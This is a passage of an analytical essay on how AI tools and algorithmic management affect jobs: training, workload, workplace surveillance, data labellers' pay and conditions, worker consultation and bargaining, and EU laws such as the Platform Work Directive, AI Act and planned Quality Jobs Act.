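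When AI takes over tasks that junior staff learn from, firms can give them other ways to practise. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), AI now drafts some documents that junior lawyers used to write, so law firms have juniors review the drafts with senior lawyers. This could teach judgement well, but it takes senior lawyers' time, and reviewing a draft may not teach someone to write one.

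### How work spread at a technology firm

In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a different problem among people who chose to use AI. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months, observing the office two days a week, following internal messages and holding more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

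Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Engineers then had to review and correct their colleagues' AI-assisted code, often through informal requests that nobody counted as part of the engineers' workload. Measuring output per person would have counted the product managers' new code but not the extra time engineers spent on it.

Employees also sent prompts over lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, but some later realised that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Many also kept several AI tasks running at once and had to keep checking on them.

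In the Copilot trial, by contrast, users worked less outside regular hours. Their tasks stayed roughly the same, so getting through email faster could let them finish earlier, while people at the technology company could always start something new. An ambitious young company may also attract people who would work through their breaks anyway, and a study of one firm can't rule this out.

Anthropic has reported a similar demand on attention among its own employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, they build tools to keep track of the agents, a kind of task that hardly existed before. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*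 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though a growing company might hold more meetings even without AI. Anthropic sells AI and has built its work around it, so it is an extreme case, useful mainly as an early sign of what other firms may face.

### Saved time and closer supervision

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers 58 American firms that use its Claude models. In 66 interviews, the researchers heard of few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the firms for variety and didn't intend them to represent the economy. All the firms were paying customers, so companies that had tried AI and given up would be missing.

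Employers got most of the benefit. Huxiu reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest. That figure may be too low, because employees have a reason to hide free time. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten saved hours a week walking their dogs. They can keep that time only while their employer doesn't know about it. Suh and Oh inferred this kind of leisure on the job from their Korean survey.

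Some managers now use AI to monitor their workers' performance. Heil (2026), in *Can My Boss See This?*, quotes a supervisor in the Anthropic study who began each day with an AI report on the speed and errors of each member of his 12-person team. If someone had fallen behind, he could ask, "Okay, what happened this hour?" At another firm, an AI agent scored customer service conversations on dozens of measures and sent the results to a dashboard. The scores came from a two-year-old model, and managers didn't take them seriously.

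According to Faisal, the study found that when leaders push automation from the top, employees may fear for their jobs, worry about surveillance and resist the new system. The quotations about monitoring come from a supervisor and executives, one of whom spoke of a "panopticon effect", after a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. These quotations show that some managers watch more closely and that executives know the risk. Learning how it feels to be on the 12-person team would require asking its members.

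Managers can also turn a tool into a means of supervision after workers have accepted it as helpful. Krzywdzinski describes a study by Monod and colleagues of an AI assistant that a company introduced to support its sales staff. Managers learned to use the data it collected to control the staff's performance and automate parts of their work, and the staff began to resist. Interviews with the staff in the first weeks would have missed this change.

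### Patterns across many sites and at one

Some of these findings recur in very different workplaces, while others depend on a single employer.

| Pattern | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Few layoffs, but less hiring | Nearly 100 OECD cases and Anthropic's 58 customers |
| Less tedious but more intense work | OECD cases in finance and manufacturing, including Austria |
| Trainees get less practice | Several teaching hospitals, with hints from software |
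| Managers use AI data to supervise more closely | Sales staff, two Anthropic customers and British call centres |
| Experienced staff feel their skill fading | One hospital system |
| AI use fills breaks and widens people's roles | One technology company, though other firms have also widened roles |

The evidence on hiring is the strongest, because payroll records show the same pattern and don't depend on what managers choose to tell interviewers. The finding that work intensifies is also well supported, but Krzywdzinski's ten studies with falling workloads show that it isn't inevitable. That experienced specialists lose skill is a good hypothesis to test in a larger study, one that measures how long people take to do the work before the tool is introduced.

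Case studies from several workplaces can still share the same bias. The OECD and Anthropic both relied on firms willing to discuss their use of AI, so the agreement between their findings is weak evidence about firms that refused.

### The people who label the data

Case studies of firms that use AI rarely include the people who prepare it. Data workers label images and text, rate an AI system's answers and check its mistakes. Some do tasks that customers believe a machine is doing. Big technology companies often hire them through chains of contractors, so they don't appear in a study of the company's own staff.

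*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Many also waited at the computer for tasks to appear. About a quarter waited more than eight hours a week, and only 30% of all respondents said they got paid for such time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour, though a payroll record would show an hourly wage of $15.

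Workers also had little control. Some had a set average time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Time pressure harms the AI system as well as the job, since raters who have to rush will approve more bad answers. In the whole survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some of the work also exposes people to disturbing material, often without any mental health support.

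The union and the advocacy group campaign for these workers, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages may not apply to all American data workers. The survey also can't show whether these jobs are worse than others the same people could get. Some workers value the flexible hours and working from home. But researchers have found similarly poor conditions among data workers in poorer countries, so weak labour laws abroad are unlikely to be the only cause.

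Data work differs most from other low-paid jobs in job security. Just over half of the data workers surveyed believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Data workers are employed to produce examples for AI, whereas top support agents supplied examples for an AI assistant only as a by-product of serving customers.

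## Consultation, bargaining and law

The Swedish insurance company changed its task-assignment software only after productivity had fallen. If managers had asked employees beforehand, they would probably have learned that people needed to open each other's files. Workers often know things about a job that managers and software suppliers don't, which is one reason to give them a say in new technology. Another is that an employer may know that a system will make jobs worse and install it anyway.

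If the problem is ignorance, consultation may be enough. Consultation requires the employer to inform workers or their representatives and listen to them, but the employer still makes the decision. If the two sides want different things, workers need bargaining, in which the employer has to reach an agreement with them. In Germany, the employer needs the works council's consent on some matters, including equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

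### An experiment in three German firms

Firms that consult their staff may have been planning better jobs anyway, so case studies can't easily show whether consultation made the difference. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) instead reports a laboratory experiment in which workers from three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system. Altering the simulation affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on a version that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

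A simulation lets people compare several versions of a system before the firm commits to one. Suppose a factory is choosing software to assign assembly tasks, and simulations produce these invented results.

| Version | Items per hour | Job quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 20 | 6 |
| Software picks each task | 25 | 4 |
| Worker picks from three tasks | 25 | 6 |
| Worker picks from three tasks, with a short pause between them | 24 | 7 |

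Letting workers choose their tasks doesn't change output, so a manager who looks only at output has no reason to offer the choice or refuse it. Consultation should be enough to win that change. The pause, however, reduces output by one item an hour. Both sides would still be better off with the software and the pause than with no software, but a manager who only has to consult workers can listen to them and still choose 25 items an hour without the pause, so workers need bargaining power to get it.

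The managers in the German experiment were talking to works councils that can block some monitoring systems in real life, so they had a reason to compromise that managers in many other countries don't have. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for consultation alone than it first appears.

The case for the agreed design also rests on the participants' own judgement. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as finding that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Milanez claims only that the people involved judged the design to do both. The participants may well be right, since they know the work, but people who have just negotiated a compromise also have a reason to think well of it.

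Real production would be a harder test of the agreement. Workers can tell within an hour whether a system is confusing, but not whether they could stand its pace for three months, and shoulder and back strain takes time to develop. Managers in a simulation can also give up some output without delaying anyone's order. Milanez recommends repeating the method with more participants, in other industries and countries. The experiment shows that people with different interests can agree on a design, but not how often they would do so or whether they would keep to it.

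### When workers get a say

Much of a system's effect on a job is settled before a supplier installs it. *Between control and participation* (2024) divides the introduction of algorithmic management into three phases: setting goals, producing data and using the data. Managers, process engineers, data scientists, workers and their representatives negotiate throughout.

An employer that first consults staff a week before installing a system has already set its goals. It may let staff choose where the screens go, but not whether the software times each task. Giving staff a say only at the start is not enough either. The sales staff whose AI assistant became a means of controlling them might have approved it at launch, because managers only later learned what they could do with its data.

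Many firms already use algorithmic management software. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), published by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, discusses a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. TUAC calls the spread of tools that monitor and evaluate workers alarming, and the protections for workers inadequate. Workers at firms that already use these tools may have missed the chance to influence a system's goals, but they can still negotiate over how managers use its data.

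### Why central and eastern Europe looks different

If workers' influence makes a difference, the same software should do less harm in countries where workers have more influence. Mariscal De Gante Martin and colleagues found a pattern like this in the AIM-WORK survey, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre carried out in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. Some forms of monitoring or algorithmic management were linked to lower autonomy or more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern member states. In western member states, workers managed this way generally had neither better nor worse job quality. The researchers conclude that labour market institutions, such as unions and works councils, are key to preventing the harm.

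Differences in the mix of jobs between countries could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the software lowers autonomy by 10 points for manual workers in every country and has no effect on office workers. If manual workers make up 60% of the people it manages in one country and 20% in another, the average loss is 6 points in the first and 2 in the second, even if the two countries have identical institutions. The survey makes this explanation plausible, since manual workers with routine tasks were more likely than people in intellectual jobs to have both standardised work and close monitoring. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also found worse conditions under the forms of monitoring and management most common in manual work. Comparing machine operators only with machine operators in other countries would help to test the explanation.

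The software itself may also differ. Social Europe reports that digital monitoring, including the most intrusive kinds, is most common in some central and eastern countries. Across the EU, employers monitor 14% of workers with cameras and 12% through their calls or emails. A Polish and a Dutch warehouse might both count as using digital monitoring even if one only logs finished orders and the other films workers all day.

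Adjusting for every such difference, though, would remove some of the effect of institutions. If a works council persuades a firm not to film its staff, it protects them by limiting monitoring. An analysis that compared only workers under identical monitoring would miss that protection.

The institutional explanation seems reasonable to me, but this comparison can't establish it. Countries with strong works councils also tend to have higher wages and more alternatives for workers who want to leave a bad job. In the model by Fahn and colleagues, better alternatives alone lead employers to offer better jobs.

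### Councils and contracts inside one country

Comparing workplaces within one country removes differences in national law and reduces differences in wages. Works councils represent about 40% of German workers, so researchers can compare plants with and without one. *Organized labor versus robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2024) uses detailed German data to study organised labour's role when robots arrive. The earlier German study found that manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers after adopting robots. Works councils are one possible reason, but plant size is another. Large plants are more likely both to have a council and to have another job for a displaced worker, so a fair comparison has to match plants by size.

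The European study of robots and workplace injuries provides more direct evidence on the difference between consulting workers and deciding with them. Injuries fell only in countries where works councils share in some decisions, as one would expect if advice alone is often not enough to get firms to give up some speed for safety.

Most American workers have neither a works council nor a union. Those with a union can get similar protection through its contract with the employer, for example through a clause that bars managers from disciplining someone based on software data alone. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, surveys unionised workers about their experience of such clauses. Asking workers is more informative than reading the contracts, because a clause may do little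 if supervisors ignore it or nobody can tell which data they used.

The title describes the contracts as protecting workers. A survey of union members can support this claim with members' accounts of how the clauses worked, but it includes no non-union workers for comparison. A union strong enough to win a clause on surveillance has probably won other improvements too, so its members might be better off even if the clause had no effect.

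### What EU law requires

EU law gives some rights to everyone in a covered group, so European employees depend less on what their own union can win. No single law covers all software that manages workers, and the existing laws have different purposes.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | Main protection | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | Information, human review and a right to contest decisions | Employees in conventional jobs |
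| AI Act | Certain high-risk AI systems used in employment | Human oversight and transparency, from December 2027 | Software that isn't AI under the Act |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Limits on the use of data and on certain automated decisions | Unreasonable targets and schedules |

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, in cleaning, care and translation as well as delivery and driving. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive as creating a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts indicate that a platform controls a courier's work, the law treats the courier as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status can change pay and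 security as well as control, because employees usually have rights to a minimum wage and sick pay that self-employed people lack.

The directive also regulates the software. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers will have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Workers' representatives will have rights to information and consultation. If software closed a courier's account, the courier could then have a person review the decision.

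Most couriers can't rely on these rights yet. A directive takes full effect only once governments write it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Stawiska reports that unions fear some of the other countries will use the change to weaken their existing labour laws.

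Subcontracting is a problem even where couriers already count as employees. A delivery platform can have a smaller company employ the riders while directing them through its own app. The presumption of employment doesn't help these riders much, because they already have an employer, but it isn't the platform that manages them. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the upper house of Germany's parliament, to make food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly. The Bundesrat had also asked the government for a draft law before the deadline.

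The AI Act covers conventional jobs too, but only when software meets its definition of AI and is used for certain purposes, such as evaluating employees. A program that follows fixed rules written by people can fall outside that definition. This distinction is odd from the standpoint of job quality, because a worker who is sent the next task after ten seconds gets the same rest whether the rule behind it was written by people or learned from data.

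Data protection law applies to both kinds of software when they use personal data, and it gives people rights over certain decisions made without human involvement. Smaller European companies report that only 2% of their decisions are fully automated, so that part of the law probably doesn't cover most decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with privacy rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. For example, a retailer might employ a picker directly, set her hourly target with a fixed formula, and have her manager sign every warning. The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her, the AI Act may not cover the formula, and the retailer can meet its data protection duties by handling her records properly, without lowering the target.

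### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, which its president announced in 2025. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for action. One is algorithmic management and AI, where the Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and protect workers from excessive monitoring. The others are health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The consultation with unions and employers closed on 28 September 2026.

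At the end of November 2026, the Act was still a plan. Aloisi and De Stefano reported then that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Pape (2026) had cautioned that summer in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a European Parliament research service briefing, that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission hadn't confirmed whether there would be one directive or several.

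Even a strong proposal would need years to take effect in workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for countries to put it into national law came five years later. Most countries missed it. At the same speed, employees would get the new protections around the end of 2031.

The European Parliament voted by 413 to 210 to ask the Commission for binding rules that go beyond software and cover psychosocial risks, meaning features of work that can harm mental health. Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, argues that employers should have to assess workload, working time, autonomy and clarity of roles, involve workers' representatives, and act on what they find. This could help the picker more than a right to know how the formula works, because the employer would have to consider whether the target is reasonable. The duty would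 also apply when a supervisor times the work with a stopwatch. The Commission has three months to respond.

### Employers' objections and the unions' case

BusinessEurope (2023), which represents European employers, asked the Commission to leave companies room to develop their own responsible approaches to AI. It suggested that employers and unions discuss a code of ethical principles that they could adapt over time, and argued that uncertainty about regulation discourages firms from using AI. Some uncertainty seems unavoidable while governments are still writing their laws. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article for the employers' law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell expect the stricter rules on automated monitoring and decisions to be challenging in some countries.

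However, uncertainty is a better argument for clear rules than for voluntary ones. If employers and unions kept adapting a voluntary code, firms would also be unsure what they would be allowed to do next year, and the code would bind only the firms that chose to follow it.

Employers have a stronger case on overlap and cost. A firm that uses an AI system to evaluate staff already has duties under data protection law, and it will have more under the AI Act. If the Quality Jobs Act requires a separate risk assessment, the firm may have to describe the same program three times. Small firms would bear the heaviest burden, because much of the cost of an assessment doesn't depend on the number of employees. A 5,000-euro assessment costs 500 euros per employee in a firm of ten and 5 euros per employee in a firm of a thousand.

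These are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but the gap in protection for the picker remains. Lawmakers could let employers use one assessment to comply with several laws, with added questions about pace and scheduling. For small firms, Williams Jimenez proposes simplified tools, less paperwork and advice before penalties, but no exemption. That seems right, since a worker in a small firm can be just as exhausted as one in a large firm and is less likely to have a union.

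The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called for EU legislation on algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026). In a later statement carried by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, it criticised the Commission for considering measures short of legislation, which it said had proved inadequate.

Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover both the design and the introduction of these systems, because workers have little influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it arrives. They also propose legal rights that would apply with or without a union. Workers would know which systems their employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions, and they could get an independent human review. Employers would have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software they bought. At the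 British call centres, neither managers nor suppliers gave agents a clear account of their scores. Being responsible for purchased software would give such employers a reason to demand an explanation from the supplier before signing the contract.

Bargaining mainly serves people who already work at the firm, a limitation its supporters say less about. A union might win a promise that nobody will lose a job to a new system, and the firm might make up for it by hiring fewer beginners. Both sides could be satisfied with that agreement, but school-leavers would have had no chance to object to it. Contractors' employees, such as the people who label data, are often left out of the negotiations too. Rules on subcontracting could help them, but rules about how an employer uses software will not get school-leavers hired.
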